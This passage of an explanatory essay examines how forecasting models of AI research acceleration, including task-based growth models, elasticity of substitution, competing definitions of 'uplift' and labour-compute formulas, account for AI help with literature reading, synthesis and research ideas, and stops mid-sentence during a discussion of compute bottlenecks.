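# How models of AI research acceleration count help with reading, synthesis and ideas

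## What it means to speed up AI research

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the research and engineering that improves AI systems. AI systems now do a good part of this work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from low single digits to over 80 per cent between January 2025 and May 2026. They also quote Google, whose staff now use AI, to varying degrees, for work that includes "research ideation".

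Forecasters build models that estimate how much AI speeds up research, for example by 1.5 times or five times. For coding, counting lines and hours is an obvious place to start. Help with reading, synthesis and ideas is harder to measure. If an AI system reads forty papers overnight and lists experiments not worth running, it has presumably sped something up, but it isn't obvious what, or by how much. It helps to start with how a researcher spends the week.

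### One turn of the research cycle

Suppose a researcher wants a language model to handle very long documents with less compute. Attention, the mechanism by which the model relates each word to the others, takes most of the compute. One known remedy is "sparse" attention, which relates each word to only a selection of the others.

The researcher first reads what other people have tried. The next step is synthesis, such as working out why two papers disagree, perhaps because one method works only in small models. This leads to an idea, such as a new rule for picking which words matter. The researcher then designs an experiment by choosing the size of the test model, a fair comparison, and the result that would count against the idea. Someone has to write and debug the code and then run it, which can mean days of waiting for chips and watching for crashes. Finally, the researcher interprets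 the result. If accuracy fell, the idea may be wrong, the test model may have been too small, or the code may contain an unnoticed bug.

Real projects are less orderly than this. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work. They described loops within loops, in which a strange result during coding starts a smaller investigation with its own hypotheses and tests. Seven of the eight mentioned studying other people's work, typically in a literature review early in a project, and described this as distinct from coming up with hypotheses.

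Research cognition, the thinking part of research, covers reading, synthesis, forming the idea, designing the experiment and interpreting the result. Coding and running the experiment are engineering. The two overlap a little. One of Owen's interviewees thought that writing the code yourself, and noticing each decision you have to make along the way, helps you understand a new problem, so an AI that takes over the coding may also take away some of the thinking.

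Three other sources divide the work in nearly the same way, but none of them makes reading a separate step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model building into engineering and research, where research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the AI 2027 scenario, splits the work into experiment selection and experiment implementation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that begins with coming up with research ideas and ranking them. Anyone who bases a model on one of these divisions has to count a literature tool as help with ideas or leave it out.

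Work on automating science in general puts reading back. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) places it first, on the grounds that everything later depends on how a system finds, filters and reuses prior work. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) makes it the raw material of ideas: the AI system under test receives a set of reference papers and a general direction, and has to propose something. (That work also uses "synthesis" for writing up finished results as a paper. Here the word means pulling together what is already known.)

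Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed that planning and forming hypotheses were extremely important to a project, yet their descriptions suggested that these steps take little dedicated time. Most of the time goes to engineering and debugging. Owen adds that nobody can measure the thinking time precisely, because it overlaps with experiment design and reading.

AI help with any of these steps also comes in degrees. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a first attempt by the research group Epoch AI to list the tasks of a frontier AI company, breaks the work into more than sixty tasks. It rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. The levels in between are partial automation. At 2, AI speeds up parts of a task while a person directs the work; at 4, AI does most of the task and a person corrects and approves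 the result. The rubric's examples of level 1, marginal help, include lookups and brainstorming, so much of what people do when they use a chatbot to work through papers would rate near the bottom of the scale. The scale measures how much of a task AI has taken over, not how much faster research goes as a result.

### Algorithms, compute and the progress multiplier

AI systems get better in two broad ways. Developers can train them with more computing power ("compute") or find methods that get more out of the same compute. The second is called algorithmic progress, and in most models of AI research acceleration it includes better data and training techniques as well as algorithms in the narrow sense.

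Effective compute measures gains from algorithms and gains from added compute on one scale. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines the progress between two models as how many times more compute developers would have needed to match the stronger one without any algorithmic innovation. If a lab triples its training compute in a year and also finds methods that get three times as much from each unit of compute, its effective compute rises ninefold. Since each tripling contributes the same factor, half of that year's progress came from algorithms and half from compute.

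Kokotajlo and Lifland also give training compute a share of roughly half in the real world. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts it nearer one third in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 Redwood Research post named after an Anthropic model. The split matters because help with research, such as a better literature review, acts on the algorithmic part and doesn't produce more chips.

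Help with reading, synthesis and ideas can change how well a lab uses the chips it has. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, treat software progress as the product of two inputs, cognitive labour and compute for experiments. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test ideas, rather than to train the final model or serve customers. A lab with many good ideas still has to wait for compute to test them.

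The research progress multiplier compares the speed of research with and without AI help. Kokotajlo and Lifland define theirs by asking how many weeks of algorithmic progress without AI would equal one week with it, while training compute stays roughly fixed. Take the lab above, and suppose it would need twelve months to triple its algorithmic efficiency unaided. With AI help it needs eight. The multiplier is

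12 ÷ 8 = 1.5.

The lab's efficiency now grows by a factor of about 5.2 (3^1.5) a year, up from 3. Compute still triples each year, so overall progress speeds up by a factor of less than 1.5.

The multiplier is the ratio of research speed with AI to research speed without it at a given moment, so it can stay at 1.5 while research slows down because the easy discoveries have been made. In the "without AI" case, Kokotajlo and Lifland still let researchers use AI systems as the subjects of experiments or to generate synthetic training data, but not to improve the training process or the choice and execution of experiments. These rules make the comparison coherent, but no company has ever run it, so every multiplier in this literature depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

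### Four meanings of "uplift"

Such estimates usually start from uplift, the gain in researchers' productivity from AI, but people use the word for different quantities. Greenblatt distinguished four of them after Anthropic published a productivity figure without making clear what it measured.

An imaginary lab shows how far they diverge. Before AI, each researcher did thirty hours of research a week: ten of coding, and twenty of reading, planning, discussing and interpreting. With AI, each still spends ten hours on coding but produces eight times as much code, with AI writing 90 per cent of the lines. The other twenty hours go as they did before.

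| Notion | The question it answers | This lab |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster would everyone have to work, without AI, to be as useful as they are now with it? | 2× |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times more staff of the same quality, without AI, would be as useful? | 4× |
| Current work acceleration | How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? | 3.3× |
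| Fraction of work done by AI | What share of the work did AI do? | 90% |

Current work acceleration is how many times longer the same work would have taken without AI. If a week's coding took ten hours with AI but would have taken eighty without it, and everything else took twenty hours either way, the week's work would have taken a hundred hours instead of thirty, which is 3.3 times as long.

Serial labour acceleration needs an assumption about what the extra code is worth. Eight times the code is not eight times the research, because code is only one ingredient. Economists often handle this with a Cobb-Douglas production function, which multiplies the ingredients together after raising each to a power equal to its share of the effort. Coding took a third of the time before AI, so

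research output = code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3).

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output grows by a factor of 2, the cube root of 8. Staff who worked at double speed without AI would produce twice as much code and other work, which would also double output. Management should therefore be indifferent between AI and double-speed staff, so the serial figure is 2.

This is so much lower than 3.3 because nobody would have bothered to write much of last week's code by hand. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives examples from that office, including a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. AI looks more helpful when we count the hours such work would have taken by hand than when we count what the work was worth. A reader commented under the Redwood Research post that current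 work acceleration and the fraction of work are relatively useless measures because both ignore how AI changes what work a company does.

The parallel figure is higher than the serial one because extra people are worth less than extra speed. Extra people duplicate one another's efforts, and they cannot start on step three before someone has finished step two. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they cannot double the factory's output in ten minutes, because improvements need several rounds of finding, building and testing. The table assumes that quadrupling the staff is worth as much as doubling its speed. That ratio is a round number for illustration, but some discount is necessary.

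The 90 per cent figure, which covers only lines of code, is the easiest to collect but the hardest to use. If the lab's activities are weighted by the hours they took before AI, coding took one third of those hours, so AI does 90 per cent of one third, or 30 per cent of the research. Neither percentage can be converted into a speed. Research in this lab goes twice as fast as it did before AI, a fifth of the tenfold speedup one might infer from people doing only a tenth of the work.

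Kwa did this calculation with real figures for Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding had taken half of researchers' time, and so took the square root of 8 and got about 2.8. With the imaginary lab's share of one third, the same increase in code would give 2. Even a correct serial figure does not measure how much faster research progresses, because faster staff still share the same experiment compute. Greenblatt warns in an earlier post, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, that fivefold labour acceleration need not make research go five times as fast.

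All the gains in this lab came from coding. Suppose AI also advises on which experiments to run, and its advice makes the average experiment 1.5 times as valuable but saves no one any time. Serial labour acceleration rises from 2 to 3, because unaided staff would have to work three times as fast to keep up. Current work acceleration stays at 3.3, because last week's experiments, once chosen, would take as long to repeat by hand as before. The fraction of code that AI writes doesn't change either. So two of the four measures don't capture one of the main ways AI could help with thinking.

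### Three ways for help with thinking to enter a model

The simplest way to count this help is as time saved on a task. If the lab's researchers spend four of their thirty hours a week reading, and a tool halves that, each of them gains two hours, about 7 per cent. If the tool made reading instantaneous, they would do thirty hours' work in twenty-six, a gain of only 15 per cent. When a model counts cognitive help only as time saved, the estimated gain will always be modest as long as the thinking takes little time, and Owen's interviewees say it does.

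Choosing better experiments has no such ceiling. If one in ten of a lab's experiments yields an improvement, and better advice raises that to two in ten, algorithmic progress doubles with the same staff and chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland use a similar case to answer an objection from Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a process you cannot speed up limits the speed of the whole. They imagine an AI that is superb at selecting experiments but poor at carrying them out, in a lab where carrying them out takes half of everyone's time. Research could still go more than twice as fast because the experiments would be better. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats the two kinds of gain separately. Automating coding lets a project carry out experiments faster, while automating research taste, the skill of choosing and learning from experiments, improves what it gets from them.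 The argument shows that large gains are possible, but whether any actual AI system gives advice that good is an empirical question.

The remaining route is wider access to existing knowledge. A tool might find a technique from another field that solves the long-document problem, in a paper that nobody at the lab would have opened, however fast they read. This gives the lab another idea to try, without shortening any task or improving the choice among the ideas it already had. The value of this depends on how often the missing idea has already been published, and there is some reason to doubt that this happens often in AI research. One of Owen's interviewees said that much of the job was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a typical research paper would never mention.

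Modellers can count a single event in any of three ways. If a tool finds a paper showing that a planned experiment will fail, one modeller could record two days of reading saved, another a better choice of experiment, and a third knowledge the lab didn't have. Each description is fair, but a model that adds up all three counts the same paper three times.

Some people who build literature-synthesis tools hope to help medicine or AI safety, but fear that the same tools will speed up work on AI capabilities. Whether they should build them depends partly on how the tools speed up research. They have little reason to worry if the tools only save reading time, but considerably more if the tools improve the choice of experiments. It also matters which fields gain most. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues point out that the order in which technologies arrive can have significant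 consequences, and that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure.

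## Task-based models: reading and ideation as shares of research work

To count help with research as time saved, a modeller needs to know each task's share of the work, how much AI speeds it up, and how far fast progress on one task can compensate for slow progress on another. Economists built models from these quantities for farms and factories long before anyone applied such models to AI labs.

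### Tasks, machines and weak links

In Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of growth, production is a collection of tasks that either a worker or a machine can do, and automation means that a machine takes over one more task. In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI, treating research as well as the production of goods as a set of tasks that machines could take over. In their model, growth can explode if machines take over every task, but until then the tasks left to people can hold it back.

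Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. In their model, a machine can completely replace a worker within a single task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how far more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, output stays finite even if nine tenths of the tasks are done in infinite amounts. For example, a lab could read every paper ever written and still have no findings if nobody interpreted its experiments.

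Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to US data and projected it forward, with machines gradually taking over research tasks as well as ordinary ones. In this projection, output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been had growth stayed constant, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. These numbers are a poor guide to an AI lab because they describe a whole economy, Jones and Tonetti call them very preliminary, and the estimates of how much of each industry machines had taken over came from ChatGPT.

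Another of their results applies better to research. A firm automates a task when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do (by at least 5 percentage points a year in their data). By the same reasoning, a literature tool that is only slightly cheaper than a research assistant adds almost nothing when a lab first adopts it, and its later value depends on how fast it improves.

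### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson (2023) brought the framework to AI forecasting in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In the model, larger training runs and better algorithms let AI do more tasks, which speeds up research on chips and algorithms and so makes the next training run more effective. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do a fifth of them. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary, sets out separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The inputs to each are capital, labour, effective compute and a "level of automation". Literature review would fall somewhere within the level of automation for software research.

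Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in a fixed year (2022 in the essay, 2020 in the mathematical summary). He converts a fraction of tasks into dollars by multiplying it by global spending on human labour, so a task's weight is roughly what people are paid for the time they spend on it. If AI researchers spend a tenth of the week reading, reading gets about a tenth of the weight, however much the rest of the project depends on it.

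Davidson says AI can "readily" do a task if using AI for it would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and workflow changes. The definition depends on what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. In AI research, Davidson expects little delay between AI being able to do a task and being used for it, because regulation is lighter there and labs have strong reasons to use their own systems.

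Davidson's conservative guess is that when AI can readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks in the wider economy, it will also have automated 20 per cent of those in AI R&D, making AI R&D about 1.3 times as fast. A more aggressive guess is 40 per cent, for a speed-up of about 1.8. Simple arithmetic gives similar numbers, since the speed-up would be 1.25 if a fifth of the work took no time and 1.67 if two fifths did. In Davidson's simulations these early gains accumulate, and automation makes AI's progress from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks about 2.5 times as fast.

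In this scheme a task is either automated or not, so help that falls short of automation is hard to count. On Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, only a 5 clearly counts as automated. A tool that doubles the speed of a literature review, while a researcher still directs it, would count for nothing. A modeller can instead split reading into smaller tasks, such as finding papers, extracting their results and judging which to trust, and count the ones AI does alone. Another option is to convert the speedup into a share of tasks automated. A tool that makes reading five times faster saves four fifths of the time, so it might count as automating four fifths of reading. This conversion is exact only when a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If researchers can substitute one task for another, the conversion overstates the help.

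Davidson also argues that partly automating a job is hard, because its tasks depend on one another in messy ways and employers have organised the work around one person who has the full context. Businesses normally reorganise to make room for machines, but that typically takes decades. In research, for example, someone who hands over the reading gets a summary but loses the half-remembered details that might have suggested an idea a month later. If that loss is large, faster reading partly hinders ideation, and a model that treats the two as separate tasks exaggerates the gain.

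There are still reasons to expect AI to automate reading before it automates choosing experiments. Davidson lists features that make a task suitable for AI, including that memorising a lot of information helps, that mistakes do little harm, and that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Literature search has most of these features, while choosing an experiment has few, since checking the choice means running the experiment.

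Later models keep the basic structure. In *GATE* (2025), for example, compute and algorithmic improvements expand the set of tasks AI can perform, and the model calculates the effects on output, savings and investment.

### A formula for partial speed-ups

Help that falls short of automation needs a model in which every task has its own speed. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, a draft note by a METR researcher, gives the standard formula for two tasks. For any number of tasks it becomes

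S = (Σ sᵢ aᵢ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)).

Here sᵢ is the share of time spent on task i before AI, aᵢ is how many times faster AI makes the task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. S is how many times more research the same people produce in the same hours, so it is a serial labour acceleration and leaves out experiment compute.

The formula follows if people divide their time as well as they can. Output is then proportional to

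(Σ wᵢ Aᵢ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)),

where Aᵢ is the output of an hour on task i and wᵢ reflects how important the task is. Each term in the sum, as a fraction of the total, equals the share of time that people give to the task. AI multiplies each Aᵢ by aᵢ. Dividing the new output by the old one leaves the original time shares, each multiplied by aᵢ^(σ−1), which is the formula for S.

At σ = 0 both exponents become −1, and the formula reduces to

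S = 1 / (Σ sᵢ / aᵢ).

This is Amdahl's law. The project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, with a set number of papers and lines of code for each finding, and the time per finding is the sum of the times for its parts. If AI doesn't speed up tasks that take 75 per cent of the time, the overall speedup S can never exceed 1/0.75, or 1.33.

At σ = 1 the formula divides by zero, so we have to take a limit. When σ is very close to 1, aᵢ^(σ−1) is approximately 1 + (σ−1) ln aᵢ. The shares add up to 1, so the whole sum is approximately 1 + (σ−1) Σ sᵢ ln aᵢ, and its logarithm is approximately (σ−1) Σ sᵢ ln aᵢ. Dividing by σ−1 gives ln S = Σ sᵢ ln aᵢ, or

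S = a₁^s₁ × a₂^s₂ × a₃^s₃ × …

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, equals 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), people keep spending the same share of their time on each task however fast it gets. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and people shift time towards those that are still slow. If σ is above 1, the tasks are substitutes, and people shift time towards those AI has made fast.

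Using one σ for every pair of tasks is crude, because some pairs substitute for each other more easily than others. An afternoon of reading can replace a week of experiments if somebody has already published the answer, but it can't replace interpreting your own results.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a research team spends 10 per cent of its time on reading, 15 per cent on ideation, 40 per cent on coding and 35 per cent on everything else. AI makes reading 5 times faster and ideation 1.5 times faster, and doesn't affect the rest.

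With fixed proportions we can simply count hours. Out of every 100 hours of work, reading falls from 10 to 2 and ideation from 15 to 10, so the same work now takes 87 hours:

S = 100 / 87 = 1.15.

At σ = 0.5,

S = (0.10/√5 + 0.15/√1.5 + 0.75)^(−2) = 1.19.

With Cobb-Douglas,

S = 5^0.10 × 1.5^0.15 = 1.25.

A tool that makes reading five times faster, together with real help on ideas, gives this team 15 to 25 per cent more research. With fixed proportions, even unlimited speed at both tasks would give the team at most 1.33 times its original output. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1.78 times. Cobb-Douglas has no ceiling, which is hard to believe at the extreme, because the team could then do research as fast as it liked by speeding up only reading and ideation, with coding and experiments still at the old pace.

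### The same help after coding is fast

Coding in the leading labs is faster than it used to be. Suppose AI has already made the team's coding ten times faster when the help with reading and ideas arrives. With fixed proportions, coding takes 4 hours instead of 40, so work that used to take 100 hours takes 64. The new help still saves 13 hours, which cuts the total from 64 to 51. That is a speedup of about 1.25 times, compared with 1.15 when coding was slow.

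In a Cobb-Douglas model, faster coding multiplies output by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, and help with reading and ideas multiplies it by 1.25, whether that help comes before or after the coding speedup.

| | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | σ = 0.5 | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | Substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and ideation help, coding slow | 1.15× | 1.19× | 1.25× | 1.48× |
| Coding 10× faster, no other help | 1.56× | 1.89× | 2.51× | 4.60× |
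| Both | 1.96× | 2.41× | 3.14× | 5.08× |
| What the help adds once coding is fast | 1.25× | 1.27× | 1.25× | 1.10× |

The cases differ because the team uses the time it saves on coding differently in each. With fixed proportions, it has no use for more code per finding, so coding falls to 6 per cent of its time. Reading and ideation rise from 25 per cent to 39, which makes help with them more valuable. With Cobb-Douglas, the team writes ten times as much code and still spends 40 per cent of its time on it, so the share of time spent on reading and ideation doesn't change, and neither does the value of help with them. If tasks are good substitutes, the team spends nearly all its time on coding, and help with reading and ideation loses most of its value.

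The order of automation changes only how much credit each step gets. With fixed proportions, the team's total speedup is 1.96 in either order. Coding is credited with a factor of 1.56 if it comes first and 1.71 if it comes second, while help with thinking is credited with 1.15 if it comes first and 1.25 if it comes second. A forecaster who estimated the value of a literature tool when people still wrote code by hand may therefore have underestimated its value to a lab where AI writes the code.

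The table also suggests that the exact value of σ matters little between 0 and 1. Once coding is fast, this help is worth between 1.25 and 1.27 anywhere in that range. It is worth much less only if research tasks are good substitutes for one another.

Kwa concludes from the growth in Anthropic's code that σ is at least 0.5. If coding took half of researchers' time and they needed code in fixed proportion to everything else, even instantaneous coding would at most double their output, including code, but code output rose eightfold. At σ = 0.3, that rise would mean that an hour of coding had become 114 times as productive and that researchers now spent only 3.5 per cent of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausibly low. At σ = 0.5, the figures would be 23 times and 17 per cent.

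This inference relies on the extra code being worth writing. AI-written code can be wordy, and researchers may write more of it because coding with AI is fun. Kwa's rough central estimate is that AI makes code 1.83 times as long, which would cut the rise to about 4.4-fold. That is still more than fixed proportions allow, though some of the excess could be barely useful code. The bound also concerns coding versus everything else combined, so it gives little idea of how easily more reading makes up for fewer ideas.

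Kwa's estimates mostly assume that AI gives no help outside coding. Relaxing that assumption has a modest effect. If AI made all non-coding work, which is half of the job, 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's Cobb-Douglas estimate of researcher uplift would rise by 14 per cent, from 2.83 to 3.22.

### How much of research is reading?

The time shares in these calculations come from interviews and guesses. Kwa's 50 per cent for coding is roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. Owen suggested measuring how much time researchers spend on each task as a natural next step. Owen also found that senior people had moved from engineering towards managing other researchers, so the shares depend on which researchers are measured.

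Owen's interviewees also disagreed widely about the size of the engineering part. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a shorter account of the same interviews, gives their reactions to an imagined AI agent that could add sparse attention to an existing model, then retrain and test it. One researcher thought such an agent would automate 60 per cent of their time, while another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

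Surveys of ordinary software developers don't settle the matter, but they suggest that job titles are a poor guide to how people spend their time. In DX's *The gap between developers’ ideal and actual workdays*, developers spent 11 per cent of their week coding, 9 per cent debugging and 12 per cent on communication and meetings. If software developers spend only a fifth of their time writing and fixing code, the 35 per cent for "everything else" in the invented team may be too low.

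The estimate depends heavily on these shares. With fixed proportions and slow coding, the same help gives only 1.06 if reading and ideation each take 5 per cent of the team's time, but 1.29 if each takes 20 per cent. Better data on how researchers spend their time would narrow the estimate more than further debate about σ.

Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI R&D tasks, published in June 2026, divides the work more finely than four invented categories do. It has six broad categories, each split into subcategories and then tasks. The category for running things, for instance, covers watching training runs, keeping computing clusters healthy and keeping deployed models reliable, a large amount of work that a literature tool doesn't help with. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI could plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It went into more detail where a task needs taste, such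 as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to make such decisions.

Epoch AI describes its ratings of these tasks as quite subjective, and the ratings cannot go directly into the formula, which needs speed-ups and time shares. To supply some of the missing data, Epoch AI suggests that researchers could report their uplift on each task, and that labs could sort their internal AI usage logs into categories such as writing experiment code and deciding which experiment to run next.

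### New tasks and better work

A fixed list of tasks describes how people worked before AI. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise the main findings, which AI systems might not need to do if they have other ways of communicating. It adds that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, in which case a list of human tasks would leave out the work behind that progress.

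Jones and Tonetti keep their list of tasks fixed by defining each task broadly. Tilling the soil, for example, is the same task whether people do it by hand, with an ox and a plough, or with a tractor guided by GPS. They treat the later methods as new procedures for an old task, and represent a better procedure as a higher speed. An AI system that reads forty papers overnight would likewise be a new procedure for finding out what is known. This approach works well enough when a new activity replaces an old one, but less well for things that nobody did before in any form.

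METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) shows how far wrong a fixed list can go. It compares three measures: how much faster people could do their old tasks with AI, current work acceleration (which METR calls uplift on new tasks), and how much the value of their work has actually grown. If people divide their time to get the most value, and judge correctly how much AI helps with each task, then

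uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

In one of METR's examples, an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents, which take one hour each, and writing pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for a pull request to one hour. The work the engineer did in a day before AI would now take 4.8 hours, an uplift of 67 per cent. But the engineer now writes many more pull requests, and the new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, an uplift of 200 per cent. If the value of the work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, it rises by 124 per cent.

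Uplift on old tasks is the same calculation as Amdahl's law, and for the invented research team with slow coding it is 1.15. If the team's work follows Cobb-Douglas, its uplift in value is 1.25 and its uplift on new tasks is 1.48. The objection is therefore right that a fixed list of tasks undercounts the uplift in value, but here asking the team how long this week's work would have taken without AI would overcount it by more.

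Both errors occur in practice. In a METR (2026) study where developers submitted their own tasks, 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the study probably missed tasks with high uplift. Epoch AI treats its estimate of the time saved on engineers' AI-assisted output as an upper bound, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

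Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would have taken eight hours without it, which looks like doing sixteen hours of work in an eight-hour day. Under Cunningham's formula, the gain in output depends heavily on σ. Output almost doubles if the reviews are as indispensable as everything else in the day (σ = 0), but it rises by 19 per cent at σ = 0.5, 5 per cent at σ = 1, and 1 per cent at σ = 2. Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up substitutes, including literature reviews and fact-checking that would not otherwise have been worth the time.

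In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call the extreme case a Cadillac task, one that people would never have done when it took longer but do often once AI makes it quick. One of them began building personal apps once AI could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app might previously have taken months, but he had built almost none before, which suggests he didn't value them much. Time saved on such tasks can exceed the value gained by any factor.

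That argument is weaker for reading than for apps, because people have a fair idea of what an app is worth before building it but don't know what is in a paper until they read it. If researchers used to skip literature searches because they underrated them, their choice is poor evidence that the searches had little value. METR concedes more generally that people divide their time according to the uplift they perceive, and that errors in that perception could even reverse its inequalities.

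The speed-up factors may also be too high. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17 per cent. The estimate assumes that a fivefold speed-up on the requests people bring to Claude also holds for the whole category of work they belong to, which is probably wrong because people bring the requests that Claude handles well. AI might make summarising a paper five times faster without speeding up work on a proof that the whole project depends on. The invented team's fivefold speed-up for reading is therefore generous.

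Improvements in quality are harder to include, though some can be converted into speed. If an AI-assisted review finds as much as a researcher would have found in five times the hours, we can set a to 5 even if the review takes as long as it did before. But a speed-up confined to ideation's 15 per cent share can't represent a better choice of experiment. Jones and Tonetti's model can capture such gains in a separate factor that multiplies the combined output of all tasks.

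## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

The hypothetical team in the time-share example does 1.15 to 1.25 times as much research with AI help. AI progress speeds up by less than that, because the help doesn't increase experiment compute or the size of training runs.

### Two discounts

In the Redwood Research post on Mythos, Greenblatt gives a rough formula for how labour and compute combine:

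speed of AI R&D = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

Labour here means serial labour acceleration, and compute means the multiple by which experiment compute has grown. The exponents add to 1, so a lab with twice the compute and staff working twice as fast would do research twice as fast. If the staff worked four times as fast and compute stayed the same, research would be 4^0.55, or about 2.14, times as fast.

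Greenblatt then allows for training compute. By his split, about two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms, and faster researchers speed up only that part:

2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3 = 1.76,

which he rounds to 1.75. The invented team's gains shrink in the same way.

| Labour speed-up | AI R&D | AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15× | 1.08× | 1.05× |
| 1.25× | 1.13× | 1.09× |
| 4× | 2.14× | 1.76× |

Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents, and finds both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. Over that range, fourfold labour makes AI progress 1.34 to 2.09 times as fast, while the team's 1.25-fold labour makes it 1.05 to 1.11 times as fast. The choice of exponent therefore affects forecasts about a heavily automated lab much more than estimates of a literature tool's value.

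Kwa points out that compute is tripling every year. By the same formula, this multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year, even if nobody works any faster. The help the team gets with reading and ideas raises research input as much as two to three months of that growth.

The discount for scarce compute applies to help that works like extra staff time. If AI advice instead made every experiment 1.25 times as informative, it would multiply the combined contribution of labour and compute by 1.25. R&D would then go 1.25 times as fast and AI progress 1.17 times as fast, about double the gain from speeding up labour alone by 1.25 times.

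### What it takes to double the pace

Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a threshold in its assessment of the risks from automated R&D. Estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to reach that threshold range from 3.5 times to perhaps 40 times.

| Estimate | What doubles | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | AI R&D | 3.5× |
| Greenblatt | All AI progress | 5.3× |
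| AI Futures model, as Greenblatt reads it | All AI progress | about 8× |
| Anthropic | All AI progress | about ten times the uplift it observed |

Kwa's 3.5 and Greenblatt's 5.3 differ only because they define progress differently. Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponents but counts only R&D, leaving out the contribution of bigger training runs. When labour is 3.5 times as fast, R&D goes twice as fast, and AI progress as a whole goes 1.67 times as fast by Greenblatt's definition.

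The gap between 5.3 and 8 comes from different assumptions. Greenblatt describes his formula as a simplified version of the AI Futures model with somewhat different constants, and small changes in the constants have a large effect on the result. If algorithms supplied half of AI progress instead of two thirds, his formula would give a required labour speed-up of 7.4.

Anthropic's figure mixes both kinds of difference. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that doubling overall progress through this channel would take uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". It reported fourfold uplift, based on a staff survey. If that meant serial labour acceleration, doubling progress would take about 40-fold acceleration, a claim Greenblatt is very sceptical of. His formula turns 40-fold labour into AI progress at 5.4 times the normal speed. He also thinks the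 true serial figure was nearer 1.55, which would lower the threshold to about 15. At that level, the formula still gives more than a tripling of progress, compared with Anthropic's doubling, so redefining uplift does not close the gap between them.

Different constants can close the gap. If the labour exponent is 0.3, which Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible, and half of progress comes from algorithms, doubling progress takes a 39-fold labour speed-up. Anthropic's claim is therefore within the range, but at its pessimistic end. Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't tell whether it reasoned this way.

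A 1.25-fold labour gain is nowhere near any of these thresholds by itself, but it matters more in a lab that has already automated most of its coding. Kwa's Cobb-Douglas estimate of the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is 2.83, which makes R&D 1.77 times as fast. Multiplying 2.83 by 1.25 gives 3.54, just enough to double the speed of R&D. The near-exact match is luck, and Kwa's central estimate, after allowing for wordy and barely useful code, is closer to 2.5. Still, help that would have gone unnoticed in 2023 could carry a lab over a threshold in 2026, because the lab is already most of the way there.

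### Can thinking replace chips?

Greenblatt's formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, so it assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 1. This σ does not measure substitution between research tasks.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from what AI companies bought. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily use chips in place of people will respond by buying far more chips per person, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions will keep the same mix. If companies minimise their costs,

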